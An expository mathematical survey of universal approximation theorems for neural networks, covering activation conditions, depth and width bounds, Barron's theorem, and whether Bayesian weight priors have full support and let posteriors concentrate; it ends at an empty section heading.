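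Baire's theorem gives one bound on the degree of σ∗φ that holds for every bump φ. For a fixed interval, let V_k be the set of bumps on it for which σ∗φ has degree at most k. Each V_k is a closed linear subspace of the space of bumps on the interval, and together they contain every such bump. By Baire's theorem, a complete space is never a countable union of closed sets with no interior, so some V_m contains a small ball. A linear subspace that contains a ball is the whole space, so σ∗φ has degree at most m for every bump φ on the interval. Shifting bumps, and cutting wide ones into narrower ones, extends the bound to all intervals. Limits of polynomials of degree at most m are also polynomials of degree at most m. Since σ is a limit of the polynomials σ∗φ, it equals such a polynomial outside a set of length zero.

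Leshno and colleagues mention shorter proofs of universality for some activation functions. If σ has a simple jump at 0, then σ(wx) with a tiny positive w approximates a step function on any bounded interval, and sums of shifted steps form staircases that can approximate any continuous function there. If σ is continuous, a deep theorem published by Laurent Schwartz in 1947 can replace the whole convolution argument.

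Smoothing requires extra units, and the theorem does not give their number. A smooth σ needs only three units to approximate x² to any tolerance, but a sum of shifted copies of ReLU needs more units as the tolerance shrinks. Chong (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Approximation Capabilities of Neural Networks*, proves the theorem algebraically for continuous σ and gives a unit count that does not depend on the tolerance, which is three for a quadratic in one input. This can't be right for ReLU. Three ReLU units give at most four straight pieces on [0, 1], so one piece covers at least a quarter of the interval, and a straight line over that length differs from x² by at least 1/128 somewhere.

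### Thresholds and directions

The theorem fails without thresholds. Leshno and colleagues give the example σ(t) = sin t, for which a network without thresholds is a sum of terms a·sin(wx). Every such sum is an odd function, so it is 0 at x = 0, where the cosine is 1. No such network can therefore approximate the cosine on [−1, 1] with a uniform error below 1. With a threshold, a single unit computes the cosine exactly, as sin(x + π/2).

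The derivative argument explains the failure. Without thresholds, only the derivatives of σ at 0 are available. The sine's even-order derivatives are zero there, so the even powers of x never appear. For σ(t) = e^t, all the derivatives at 0 equal 1, and thresholds make no difference, because e^(wx + b) = e^b·e^(wx) and the output weight can absorb the factor e^b. ReLU without thresholds is more limited than the sine, since with one input it gives only functions made of two straight pieces that meet at the origin.

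The weights must also point in enough directions. Suppose each weight vector must be a multiple of a vector in some set A. Leshno and colleagues show that the networks remain universal exactly when no nonzero homogeneous polynomial vanishes on all of A. (A polynomial is homogeneous if all its terms have the same degree, like w₁² − 3w₁w₂.) If A contains only the two axis directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), then w₁w₂ vanishes on it, so the networks are not universal. Each unit then depends on only one input, and the networks have the form f(x) + g(y). The best such approximation to xy on the unit square is x/2 + y/2 − 1/4, which is off by 1/4 at every corner. With two inputs, no finite set A is enough, because multiplying linear polynomials that each vanish on one vector in A gives a homogeneous polynomial that vanishes on all of A.

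### What changes with depth

A second layer of quadratic units squares quadratics, so the output can have degree 4. The best polynomial of degree 4 differs from |x| by at most about 0.068 on [−1, 1], compared with 0.125 for one layer. With L layers the degree is at most 2^L. At any fixed depth, some error remains however wide the network is, but it shrinks as layers are added.

So polynomial activations can work if the depth is unlimited, and Kidger and Lyons (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* that they work even in narrow networks. Their theorem covers every continuous σ that is not affine (not of the form ct + e) and is continuously differentiable at some point, with a non-zero derivative there. With d inputs and one output, networks of unlimited depth with d + 3 units in every hidden layer are universal on closed bounded regions.

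The construction uses most units as memory. Near a point α where σ has a non-zero derivative, the graph of σ is almost straight, so

(σ(α + hx) − σ(α)) / (hσ′(α))

is close to x when h is small. A unit can therefore pass a number on to the next layer almost unchanged, and the network carries the inputs along in this way while the remaining units calculate. When σ(t) = t², two units multiply exactly, because a product is a difference of two squares. The network multiplies its way through a polynomial one term at a time and keeps a running total. Any other polynomial σ that is not affine can imitate t², through the same kind of second difference that produced x² from exponentials.

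The condition on the derivative is sufficient but not necessary. Kidger and Lyons also prove universality for some activation functions that have no derivative anywhere.

Modern networks contain operations that act on many numbers at once, such as the attention operation in transformers, which mixes information from different positions in a text. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, extended the characterization to these in June 2026. Their networks draw on a fixed collection of continuous functions, each of one or more variables, and both width and depth are unlimited. The theorem says that the networks are universal if and only if the collection contains a function that is not affine. It makes two assumptions:

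- Several functions from the collection can act side by side in one layer, each on its own block of numbers.
- All the functions are definable in one "o-minimal structure". This is a family of sets that contains the solutions of all polynomial equations and is closed under operations such as unions, complements and projections. On the real line, it contains only finite unions of intervals and points.

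The logistic function, ReLU, polynomials and the exponential are all definable. The sine on the whole real line is not, because it has infinitely many isolated zeros. It is still universal with a single hidden layer, so definability is not necessary for universality. Kratsios and colleagues use definability to exclude pathological functions, and their bounds on network size rely on it.

The characterization does not seem to need definability. A continuous function of several variables that is not affine must fail to be affine along some straight line. Restricted to that line, it is an activation function of one variable. If this function is not a polynomial, the theorem of Leshno and colleagues applies, and if it is a polynomial, the theorem of Kidger and Lyons applies. The assumption about side-by-side functions is harder to drop. Convolutional and graph networks constrain their weights,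 and Kratsios and colleagues warn that one should not expect these networks to be universal without further assumptions.

### Unbounded input regions

All these results concern closed bounded regions. Networks of sigmoids can't uniformly approximate sin x along the whole real line, but van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, found that networks with one hidden layer can uniformly approximate, over all of space, any continuous function that tends to 0 far from the origin. This holds if σ is continuous, not a straight line, and approaches a straight line at each end, as ReLU and the sigmoids do.

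The result is surprising because, with two or more inputs, no network of this kind except the zero network tends to 0 in every direction. Each unit is constant along a whole line or plane. Van Nuland's construction in the plane adds up ridges that all pass through the origin. For example, 100 ridges in evenly spaced directions, each of height 1/100, add up to a peak of height 1 at the origin. Far away, the ridges spread apart, so no point lies on more than one of them and the sum is at most 1/100.

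The exact condition on σ is that one-input networks can uniformly approximate at least one non-zero function that tends to 0 at both ends of the line. ReLU meets this condition because three units can form a tent function, which is zero outside an interval. The sine fails it because sums of sines keep returning close to their earlier values, so a uniform limit of them can't tend to 0 unless it is zero everywhere. Sine networks are universal on every bounded region, but they can't uniformly approximate non-zero functions that tend to 0 on the whole line.

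Depth also matters more on unbounded regions. One example is a smooth version of the logical AND, a function of two inputs that tends to 1 where both are large and positive and to 0 deep in the other three quadrants. In a network with one hidden layer of sigmoids, along all but a few exceptional lines through the origin, each unit tends to 1 in one direction and to 0 in the other. The network's limits in the two directions therefore add up to the same number c for all these lines. The AND function's two limits add up to 1 along the diagonal (1, 1) and to 0 along (1, −1). Since c differs from either 1 or 0 by at least 1/2, the network has an error of at least 1/4 somewhere, whatever its width. Two hidden layers can approximate this function, and van Nuland proves that for sigmoids a third layer adds nothing.

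Hornik's L^p theorem covers inputs from all of space if σ is bounded. For unbounded σ, the inputs must not be too spread out. *Universal Approximation Results for Neural Networks with Non-Polynomial Activation Function* (Neufeld and Schmocker, 2024) shows that one hidden layer is enough for a small L^p error if σ is continuous, is not a polynomial, and grows more slowly than (1 + |t|)^γ for some γ > 0, and if the mean of (1 + |x|)^(γp) over the inputs is finite. For ReLU and the root-mean-square error, Gaussian inputs meet this condition. Inputs with infinite variance do not, and a single ReLU unit can then have an infinite mean square.

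Neufeld and Schmocker also prove a weighted version of uniform approximation, which divides the error at x by (1 + |x|)^γ. In this version sin x can be approximated again, but the guarantee weakens away from the origin. With γ = 2, a weighted error of 0.01 allows an actual error of 0.01 at the origin and about 100 at |x| = 100.

If the error is instead the integral of |f(x) − g(x)|^p over all of space, with no probability distribution to reduce the weight of distant inputs, networks with one hidden layer are not universal for two or more inputs. Each hidden unit's output is constant along lines that extend to infinity, so every such network except zero has an infinite integral. Kidger and Lyons show that deep ReLU networks are universal in this sense, with d + 2 units per layer for d inputs and one output. The networks approximate the target on a large bounded region, then use maximum and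 minimum operations, which ReLU units compute exactly, to make the output zero everywhere outside it.

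## How large must the network be?

The density theorems show that some finite width is enough for each target and tolerance, but not how large that width is. Calculating a sufficient width requires an assumption about the target. For a polynomial of degree four in ten inputs, about a thousand units are enough at any tolerance. If we know only that the target has ten inputs and a slope of at most 1, the standard guarantee for an error of 0.1 requires about ten billion parameters.

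### Polynomials

A polynomial of degree k in d inputs has C(d + k, k) coefficients, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. According to Chong, one hidden layer with that many units can approximate every such polynomial to any accuracy. For ten inputs and degree four, this gives C(14, 4) = 1001 units, regardless of the accuracy required.

The count fails for ReLU, as the case of x² showed, but it holds for smooth non-polynomial activation functions such as the logistic function. If σ and its first four derivatives are nonzero at a threshold b, then for small h the unit σ(h w·x + b) is close to a polynomial of degree four in x. A network with 1001 such units, each with its own direction w, has 1001 output weights, as many as the target has coefficients. For almost every choice of directions, some set of output weights matches all the coefficients.

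As with the three exponential units for x², a smaller tolerance requires larger weights, not more units. The error shrinks in proportion to h, while the output weights can grow like 1/h⁴, so halving the error can make the weights 16 times larger. The units' weighted outputs then have to cancel almost exactly.

Since polynomials approximate every continuous function, the count also bounds the number of units for other continuous targets. If the target's slope is bounded, a polynomial of degree about 1/ε is enough for an error of ε, so a number of units of order ε^(−d) is enough. Chong states this order for all continuous functions, but the paper's formula gives more units for rougher ones, such as order ε^(−2d) for a function that can change as steeply as √x near 0.

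### Functions with r derivatives

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, show that ReLU networks with W parameters can approximate every function with r derivatives, all bounded by 1, with a uniform error of order W^(−r/d). The depth of these networks grows only logarithmically with W.

If the constant factor is 1, then with r = 1, ten inputs and an error of 0.1, W^(−1/10) = 0.1, so W = 10^10. With 20 inputs, W would be 10^20. This exponential growth with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality. With more derivatives, W can be smaller. For ten inputs, r = 5 would give W = 100 if the constant factor were still 1, but that factor depends on r and d and may be large.

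Counting functions shows where the 10^10 comes from. We can divide the ten-dimensional cube into 10^10 cells of side 0.1 and put a bump in each cell, pointing either up or down. With a slope of 1, a bump can be 0.05 high. The choices of direction give 2^(10^10) functions, and any two of them differ by 0.1 somewhere. A method that approximates all of them with an error below 0.05 must produce a different approximation for each, so its parameters must hold at least ten billion bits.

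That is a bound on bits, and a single real number can hold any number of bits, so a bound on the number of parameters needs a further assumption. In *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989) assumed that the parameters depend continuously on the target function. Under this assumption, no method with W parameters, neural or not, can achieve an error of smaller order than W^(−r/d) for all functions with r bounded derivatives.

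The Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology explains why. It states that every continuous map from a sphere of dimension W to lists of W numbers sends some two opposite points to the same list. For example, at any moment two opposite points on the Earth's surface have the same temperature and pressure. The functions with one bump in each of W + 1 cells, with heights between −h and h and at least one bump at height h or −h, form a surface like a sphere of dimension W. A continuous choice of the W parameters therefore gives some function g and its negative −g the same parameters, and so the same network. Since g and −g are 2h apart, the network is at least h away from one of them. The cells have a side of about W^(−1/d), so the bumps can have height about W^(−r/d).

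A network's weights do not have to depend continuously on the target function. Yarotsky's *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (2017) cites a proof by Kainen and colleagues that the best weights generally jump as the target changes, even with one hidden layer.

### Barron's theorem

A bound for all functions with r derivatives is a bound for the worst of them. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measured the difficulty of a target by its Fourier transform, which writes the function as a sum of waves. The measure is

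C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

where |f̂(ω)| is the strength of the wave with frequency vector ω. Strong waves of high frequency make C large.

If C is finite and the inputs lie in a ball of radius R, some network with one hidden layer of m sigmoidal units has a mean squared error of at most (2RC)²/m. The bound holds for every probability distribution of the inputs on the ball, although the network may depend on the distribution. The exponent of m does not depend on the number of inputs. For the bell-shaped function e^(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d, so with ten inputs and R = 1 the bound is 40/m. In that case, 4,000 units, or about 48,000 parameters, are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

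The Fourier formula expresses f, up to an additive constant, as an average of infinitely many step functions, each of height at most 2RC. If m of these steps are drawn at random and averaged, the expected squared error at each input is at most (2RC)²/m. This bound depends on the number of steps drawn, just as the error of a poll depends on how many people answer and not on the size of the country. Some draw must therefore have a squared error, averaged over inputs, of at most (2RC)²/m, and steep sigmoidal units can approximate its steps.

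The advantage comes from adjusting the units to the target. Barron also proved that if one fixes m functions in advance and adjusts only their output weights, the worst root-mean-square error over all targets with the same C shrinks no faster than m^(−1/d). With d = 10 inputs, halving that error can take 1,024 times as many functions, while quadrupling the number of units halves Barron's error bound for networks.

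But the constant C, an integral over all d-dimensional frequency vectors, can grow exponentially with d. For example, the wave 1.06 cos t − 0.35 cos 3t stays between −1 and 1, but the sizes of its two coefficients add up to 1.41. The product of d such waves, one for each input, also stays between −1 and 1, but the sizes of its coefficients add up to 1.41^d, and C is at least √d times that. This lower bound on C is about 100 for ten inputs and 10^16 for a hundred, and the number of units in Barron's bound grows with the square of C. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, says that C is exponentially large for many products of this kind and for many radial functions, which depend only on the distance from the origin.

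Barron's theorem is compatible with the W^(−r/d) rate because it covers fewer functions. C is guaranteed to be finite on a bounded region if the function has continuous partial derivatives of order d/2 + 2, rounded down. For ten inputs that means seven derivatives, and with r = 7 the smoothness rate is W^(−0.7), which is faster than Barron's m^(−1/2) for the root-mean-square error. Barron's rate is close to the best possible when there are many inputs. He reports that the worst-case squared error for sigmoidal units can't fall faster than m^(−1−2/d), which is m^(−1.2) for ten inputs. In *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n Widths*, Siegel and Xu (2024) have since proved sharp lower bounds for ReLU and for many sigmoidal functions.

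A target can also be easy to approximate because a short calculation produces it. Kratsios and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a road network. With ten points, the inputs are 45 direct distances, and the smoothness rate with r = 1 gives about 10^45 parameters for an error of 0.1. But the standard algorithm takes about 1,000 additions and 1,000 comparisons, which a neural network can carry out step by step. Kratsios and colleagues prove that neural networks can imitate such calculations with roughly as many units as the calculation has operations.

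### What depth changes

Composition makes some functions much cheaper for deep networks. On the interval from 0 to 1, two ReLU units compute the tent

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying T to its own output gives two teeth, and each further layer doubles the number. Ten layers of two units therefore produce a sawtooth with 512 teeth, made of 1,024 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units has at most m + 1 pieces. It needs at least 1,023 units to get within an error of less than 1/2, since it has to cross the height 1/2 on every one of the 1,024 pieces.

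Matus Telgarsky extended this argument in 2016 to networks with several layers. For every k, there is a ReLU network with about 2k³ layers and 3k³ units that differs by at least 1/64 on average from every network with at most k layers and 2^k units.

Sawtooths are also useful for ordinary functions. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review the construction

x² = x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …,

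in which stopping after J teeth functions leaves an error of 4^(−(J+1)). Two units per layer compute the next sawtooth and a third carries the running total. Ten layers, or 30 units, give an error of about 0.0000002. One hidden layer needs at least 724 ReLU units for the same accuracy. Each further layer divides the error by four, while a network with one hidden layer must double its width to do so.

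Yarotsky's *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) reaches the W^(−r/d) rate up to a logarithmic factor. It approximates squares with a deep ReLU network, builds products from squares and polynomials from products, and then uses local polynomials to approximate smooth functions. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can't reach this rate for very smooth functions, because its output is piecewise linear and straight pieces approximate a curve poorly.

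Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir showed in 2016 that adding a second hidden layer can exponentially reduce the number of units needed. They constructed a nearly radial function of d inputs that a network with two hidden layers can approximate with a number of units polynomial in d. With one hidden layer, the number of units must be exponential in d to bring the mean squared error below a certain constant, for a particular distribution of inputs. Two hidden layers work well because the first can approximate the squared distance from the origin, which is a sum of one-variable functions, and the second can apply a one-variable function to the result. Barron had already suggested giving a one-hidden-layer network the squares of the inputs as extra inputs, which has a similar effect.

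For functions with r derivatives, depth can at most double the exponent of W. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk prove that deep ReLU networks with W parameters can achieve an error of order W^(−2r/d), and that no network with a piecewise polynomial activation can do better. In the example with ten inputs, this reduces the number of parameters from 10^10 to 10^5, but the network needs a depth of nearly the same order as W. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, had shown that the fastest rate requires such depth, and that a constant width is then enough.

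The networks that achieve the faster rates store many values in one weight. For example, the weight 0.1011 in binary holds the four answers yes, no, yes, yes. Doubling it moves the first digit to the left of the point, where a steep pair of ReLU units can read and remove it. Each later layer reads the next digit. The stored digits jump when a value crosses a rounding boundary, so the weights cannot depend continuously on the target, and the bound of DeVore and colleagues does not apply.

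### How narrow can a deep network be?

If depth is unlimited, the width can stay small, but it has a minimum. If the first hidden layer has fewer units than there are inputs, its weighted sums are constant along some direction, and so is the network's output, whatever σ is and however many layers follow. Let the target be the largest absolute difference between any input and 1/2. Moving along that direction from the centre of the cube to its boundary raises the target from 0 to 1/2 but leaves the output unchanged, so the network's uniform error is at least 1/4.

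With ReLU, width d also fails. For example, a network of width 2 cannot closely approximate a hill on the unit square with height 1 at the centre and 0 around the edge. The hill's contour lines are closed loops, but Jesse Johnson proved that contour lines cannot form closed loops in networks of width d with ReLU or many other activation functions. The network's contour line through the centre therefore runs out to the edge. The network has the same value at the centre and at that edge point, where the hill's heights are 1 and 0, so its error is at least 1/2 at one of them. Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke proved in 2017 that width d + 1 is enough for ReLU networks with one output, so the minimum width for these networks is exactly d + 1.

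For nearly all other non-polynomial activation functions, Kidger and Lyons showed that width d + 2 is enough, one less than in their theorem that also covers polynomials. These results guarantee only that a deep enough network exists. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk showed that width 2d + 10 (30 for ten inputs) also achieves nearly the best possible error for the number of parameters, for any smoothness r.

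### A fixed number of units

With one hidden layer and two or more inputs, no fixed width is enough, because each unit σ(w·x + b) is constant in any direction perpendicular to w. In a network with two units, let v₁ and v₂ be directions in which the first and second unit, respectively, are constant. If we add the network's values at two opposite corners of a parallelogram with sides along v₁ and v₂, and subtract its values at the other two corners, the result is zero because each unit's contributions cancel in pairs. With m units, the same cancellation happens over 2^m points.

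*Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses the target e^(|x|²), for which no choice of directions makes such sums vanish everywhere. The possible sets of m directions form a closed bounded set, so the violation can't become arbitrarily small, and for each m the error stays above some positive bound. The proof uses derivatives instead of sums over points and covers all locally integrable σ, including every continuous one. Therefore, a weight prior over one-hidden-layer networks of a fixed width can't have full support when there are two or more inputs.

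With one input, there is no direction perpendicular to the weight along which a unit must stay constant, and a specially built σ can make a single unit universal. The polynomials with rational coefficients form an infinite list, and they come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on [0, 1]. Let σ follow the first polynomial between 0 and 1, the second between 2 and 3, and so on, with connecting pieces in the gaps. With a suitable threshold b, the unit σ(x + b) then reproduces any polynomial on the list. Guliyev and Ismailov published a single-unit construction in 2016.

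For several inputs, Maiorov and Pinkus proved in 1999 that two hidden layers of fixed size are enough with a suitable smooth sigmoid. Cheng and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for d ≥ 2 inputs, d + 1 hidden units are enough with the right σ and no network with fewer is universal. The lower bound follows from the two failures above, because a network with at most d hidden units either has one hidden layer of fixed width or has fewer than d units in its first layer.

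The construction uses d units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The first-layer units round the inputs down to a grid, and a weighted sum of their outputs gives the number of the grid cell that contains x. The last unit looks up the target's value in that cell. On the positive half of the line, σ lists the digits of every whole number in every base, one number after another. The last unit's threshold marks where the digits of one particular number begin, and the cell number is the offset from there to the digit for that cell. For a given grid and range of values, this threshold is the only parameter that depends on the target.

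The number of units stays fixed, but the threshold needs more bits as the tolerance shrinks. A second version of the construction stores only the differences between neighbouring cells, which takes about 2.3 bits per cell. For two inputs, a target that changes by at most 1 across the square and a tolerance of 0.1, the grid has 21² = 441 cells and the threshold has about 1,000 bits, while ordinary computer arithmetic uses numbers of at most 64 bits. For ten inputs, the grid has 21^10 cells and the threshold of this 11-unit network takes up about five terabytes.

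Cheng and colleagues tested the construction in exact arithmetic on six functions of two or three inputs, with stored numbers of up to about ten million bits. The error was below the tolerance at all of the roughly 3,000 test points per function. They warn that the activation function is a lookup table, unsuited to practical networks, and that its stored numbers require far more precision than ordinary training uses.

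Simpler activation functions require a few more units. If σ(t) is 2^t − 1 for negative t and t rounded down to a whole number for positive t, d + 3 units are enough. A continuous σ can't achieve the minimum of d + 1, at least for two inputs, and the smallest number for a continuous σ is an open problem. An earlier construction by Zhang and colleagues, with a simple continuous σ, used up to 396d(2d + 1) units, or 83,160 for ten inputs.

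The lower bound on the number of bits holds for every σ, because the counting argument with the small bumps applies to every network. The choice of σ does affect how the network distributes the bits over its parameters. The table compares three ways of approximating functions with bounded slope, with all constant factors set to 1 in the example.

| Network | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Example: 10 inputs, error 0.1 |
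|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, depth of order log(1/ε) | ε^(−d) | About log(1/ε) | 10^10 parameters of a few bits |
| ReLU, depth close to the number of parameters | ε^(−d/2) | ε^(−d/2) | 10^5 parameters of 10^5 bits |
| Special σ, d + 1 units | 3d + 3 | ε^(−d) in one of them | 33 parameters, one of 10^10 bits |

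## Does a weight prior give every function some probability, and can data then find it?

For each function and tolerance, a universal approximation theorem guarantees that some set of weights approximates the function that closely. Nearby weights are nearly as good, so a prior can have full support, which is claim (b). These weights can have a total prior probability of around 10^−63 even in a network with ten hidden units. Whether data can outweigh such a small probability depends on the number of observations, the smoothness of the function and the number of inputs.

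### From one good network to a region of good networks

Suppose some setting of the weights brings the network within ε/2 of a continuous function f on a bounded region. If σ is continuous, there is a δ > 0 such that changing each weight by at most δ changes the output by at most ε/2 everywhere in the region. The weights within δ of the original setting form a box, and every network in it is within ε of f on the region. A prior with a positive density everywhere gives this box positive probability.

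For example, take the parabola 2x(1 − x) on [0, 1] and the two-unit ReLU network

max(0, x + 1/16) − 2 max(0, x − 1/2).

The network's graph is a tent that stays within 1/16 of the parabola. If each of the six weights changes by at most δ, a unit with output weight a changes the network's output by at most δ times the unit's largest value, plus (|a| + δ)·2δ. For the two units together, this bound is about 7.6δ + 4δ², which is less than 1/16 for δ = 0.008. Every network whose weights lie in this box, within 0.008 of the original weights, is therefore within 1/8 of the parabola. Under independent standard Gaussian weights, the box has a probability of about 2 × 10^−15. The neighbourhood of the parabola has a higher probability than the box because other weights give the same functions. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's input weight and threshold and halving its output weight leaves the function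 unchanged.

The argument needs a good network to start from, which a fixed width may not contain but a random width provides. Suppose that every width has positive probability and that the weights have a positive density at each width. For any f and ε, some width k contains a network within ε/2 of f, and the neighbourhood of f has a probability of at least

P(width = k) × P(box, given width k) > 0.

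ReLU networks with d + 1 units per layer are universal if their depth is unlimited, so a prior with fixed width d + 1 and positive probability on every depth also has full support.

Alternatively, a modeller can widen the network as more data arrive. The prior at any fixed width lacks full support, but for each f and ε, the prior at every sufficiently large width gives the ε-neighbourhood of f positive probability. Infinite width is a separate case because draws from the limiting prior are not finite networks.

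The density doesn't have to be positive everywhere. Chong proves that networks remain universal under any upper bound on the size of the output weights. For example, 1,000 copies of a unit, each with output weight 0.01, can replace one unit with output weight 10. With ReLU, one can also shrink a unit's hidden weights and threshold, enlarge its output weight to compensate, and then split the unit into copies. So a uniform prior on [−1, 1] for every weight has full support with ReLU, provided the random width has no upper limit.

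The prior must also allow nonzero thresholds. If all thresholds are zero, every ReLU or tanh network outputs 0 at x = 0, so the prior gives probability zero to the functions that stay within 0.9 of the constant 1. A positive density for the thresholds removes the problem. For ReLU, fixing every threshold at 1 is also enough. A unit with threshold b > 0 is b times a unit with threshold 1 and input weights divided by b, and the identity max(0, t) = t + max(0, −t) turns a unit with a negative threshold into an affine function plus a unit with a positive threshold.

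### Random hidden weights and fitted output weights

In the box argument, every weight must land in its interval in the same draw. A good approximation is much more likely if the modeller draws only the hidden weights and thresholds at random and then fits the output weights, since the fit can give a badly placed unit an output weight of zero.

*Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks* (Hart, Hook and Dawes, 2020) used this idea for recurrent networks whose internal weights keep their random starting values. The theorem covers tanh and similar activation functions, and targets with continuous first derivatives on the unit cube. The hidden weights and thresholds are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every region of values positive probability. For every ε > 0 and every probability α < 1, there is a width N such that, with probability greater than α, some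 output weights bring the network and its derivatives within ε of the target and its derivatives.

The proof starts from a good network with, say, ten hidden units. Around each unit's hidden weights there is a region of values that would work almost as well. If each region has probability 0.001, about 6,900 random draws will include at least one in a given region with probability 0.999. With one such batch for each region, 69,000 units in all, every region contains a draw with probability 0.99. One unit from each region gets the output weight of the corresponding unit in the good network, and all other output weights are set to zero.

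Li and Yang (2022), in *Universality and approximation bounds for echo state networks with random weights*, use all the random units. They show that some function close to the target is an average of g(w, b)σ(w·x + b) over the distribution of the weights, for a bounded function g. If each of the N random units has output weight g(w, b)/N, the network's output approaches this average as N grows, by the law of large numbers. The result holds for every continuous, non-polynomial σ(t) that grows no faster than some power of |t|, if the weights have a finite moment of the same order. With ReLU, the distribution of each weight only has to cover an interval around zero.

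Neither theorem gives a rate, but *Approximation Bounds for Random Neural Networks and Reservoir Systems* (Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2020) proves one for ReLU. For sufficiently regular targets, the mean squared error, averaged over the random hidden weights and the inputs, is at most C*/N. The weight distribution does not depend on the target, but C* does, and it is large if the target has strong components at frequencies that the random weights rarely cover.

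This is consistent with Barron's lower bound of order m^(−1/d) for functions fixed in advance, because the two results concern different targets. For uniformly distributed hidden weights, Gonon and colleagues assume much more smoothness than Barron does. For an integrable target with an integrable Fourier transform, it is enough that its derivatives up to order d + 3 (thirteen for ten inputs) are square-integrable.

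Once the hidden weights are fixed, the network is linear in its output weights, and finding the best ones is an ordinary least-squares problem.

### How small the probability can be

When all the weights are random, the probabilities are tiny. A tanh network with one input and ten hidden units has 30 weights. A standard Gaussian weight falls within 0.01 of a given value near zero with probability about 0.008, so all 30 do with probability about 0.008^30, or 10^−63.

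Other boxes of weights give the same functions. Renumbering the ten units doesn't change the output, and reversing the signs of a unit's output weight, input weight and threshold together doesn't either, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). This gives 10!·2^10, or about 4 × 10^9, copies of the box. If the copies don't overlap, their total probability is about 4 × 10^−54.

Weights far from zero are much less likely. If all 30 target values were 2 instead of near zero, the probability of the box would drop from 10^−63 to 10^−89. Networks that use large weights to save units are far less probable still. For example, the three exponential units that approximate x² to within 0.0008 have output weights 100, −200 and 100. The standard Gaussian density at these three values is about 10^−13,030. The density of a Cauchy distribution, which falls only in proportion to 1/a² for large a, is about 10^−14 there.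 The number of units is therefore a poor guide to how probable a network is, and theorems about Gaussian priors need approximating networks whose weights stay small.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely the random starting distribution of a language model, Pythia 31M, is to produce a network close to the trained one. "Close" means lying in a region around the trained weights where the predictions differ from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimated the probability at one in 10^360,000,000. Their method tends to underestimate the size of the region, although they reduce this bias, and it doesn't count equivalent networks elsewhere in the space of weights.

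### When the data can outweigh a small prior probability

Data can overcome a small prior probability because the prior stays fixed while the evidence grows with the number of observations n. Suppose the measurements have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A function at a root-mean-square distance r from the true one typically has a likelihood smaller than the true function's by a factor of about e^(−nr²/2). The probability 10^−63 is about e^−145, and the likelihood of a wrong function at a distance of 0.2 typically falls by that factor, relative to the true function's, after about 7,200 observations.

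This suggests a general condition on the prior Π. Let ε_n be an error that shrinks as n grows. The prior has to satisfy

Π(functions within ε_n of f) ≥ exp(−c·n·ε_n²)

for some constant c. The right-hand side is roughly the factor by which a function at distance ε_n falls behind after n observations. The condition is stronger than full support, which only requires the left-hand side to be positive.

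Prior mass near f isn't enough for the data to find f. Any one wrong function rarely fits the data better than f, but a flexible prior contains an enormous number of wrong functions, and some may happen to fit the noise. The likelihood ratio of any wrong function to f, averaged over data sets generated from f, is exactly 1, because rare data sets with huge ratios balance the typical ones. The standard proofs therefore also show that all but an exponentially small part of the prior lies in a set of functions of limited complexity, small enough for the data to rule out all its members far from f together.

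Doob's theorem, an older result, guarantees without these conditions that the posterior concentrates on the truth, except for a set of true parameters with prior probability zero. Coker, Pradier and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Towards Expressive Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain that this is little help with an unlimited number of units, because in infinite-dimensional spaces the exceptional set can be very large and may contain the true function.

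Lee proved in 2000 that the posterior finds the true function for one-hidden-layer logistic networks with Gaussian priors, if the width grows with the number of data points n or has a prior of its own. Lee verified two conditions on the prior. The prior probability of weights beyond a certain bound, which may grow with n, must be at most e^(−nr) for some r > 0. The prior probability of each neighbourhood of the truth must exceed e^(−nν) for every ν > 0 once n is large enough. Coker and colleagues extended the result to networks of bell-shaped units whose number and centres are random. Neither theorem shows how fast the error shrinks.

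The speed follows from counting weights. Let β be the smoothness of the target. For β = 1 its slope is bounded, for β < 1 its value can change by as much as a multiple of |x − y|^β between x and y, and for β > 1 it has correspondingly more derivatives. An approximation within ε takes about ε^(−d/β) weights, and confining each weight to a small enough interval costs a factor of some power of ε. The prior probability of the neighbourhood is then about exp(−ε^(−d/β) log(1/ε)). Setting the exponent equal to nε² and dropping the logarithm gives

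ε_n = n^(−β/(2β+d)).

The table shows the n that this formula gives for an error of 0.1, with all constants set to 1.

| Inputs d | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 320 | 160 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 10^7 | 10,000 |

The constants matter in practice. For one input, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the count gives about ten units, as in the tanh example. The probability in that example, 10^−63, equals exp(−nε²) when n is about 14,500, whereas the table lists 1,000. The growth with d does not depend on the constants. It is also not specific to networks, because statisticians have shown that no method has a faster worst-case rate for functions of smoothness β.

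### Sparse networks and fully connected networks

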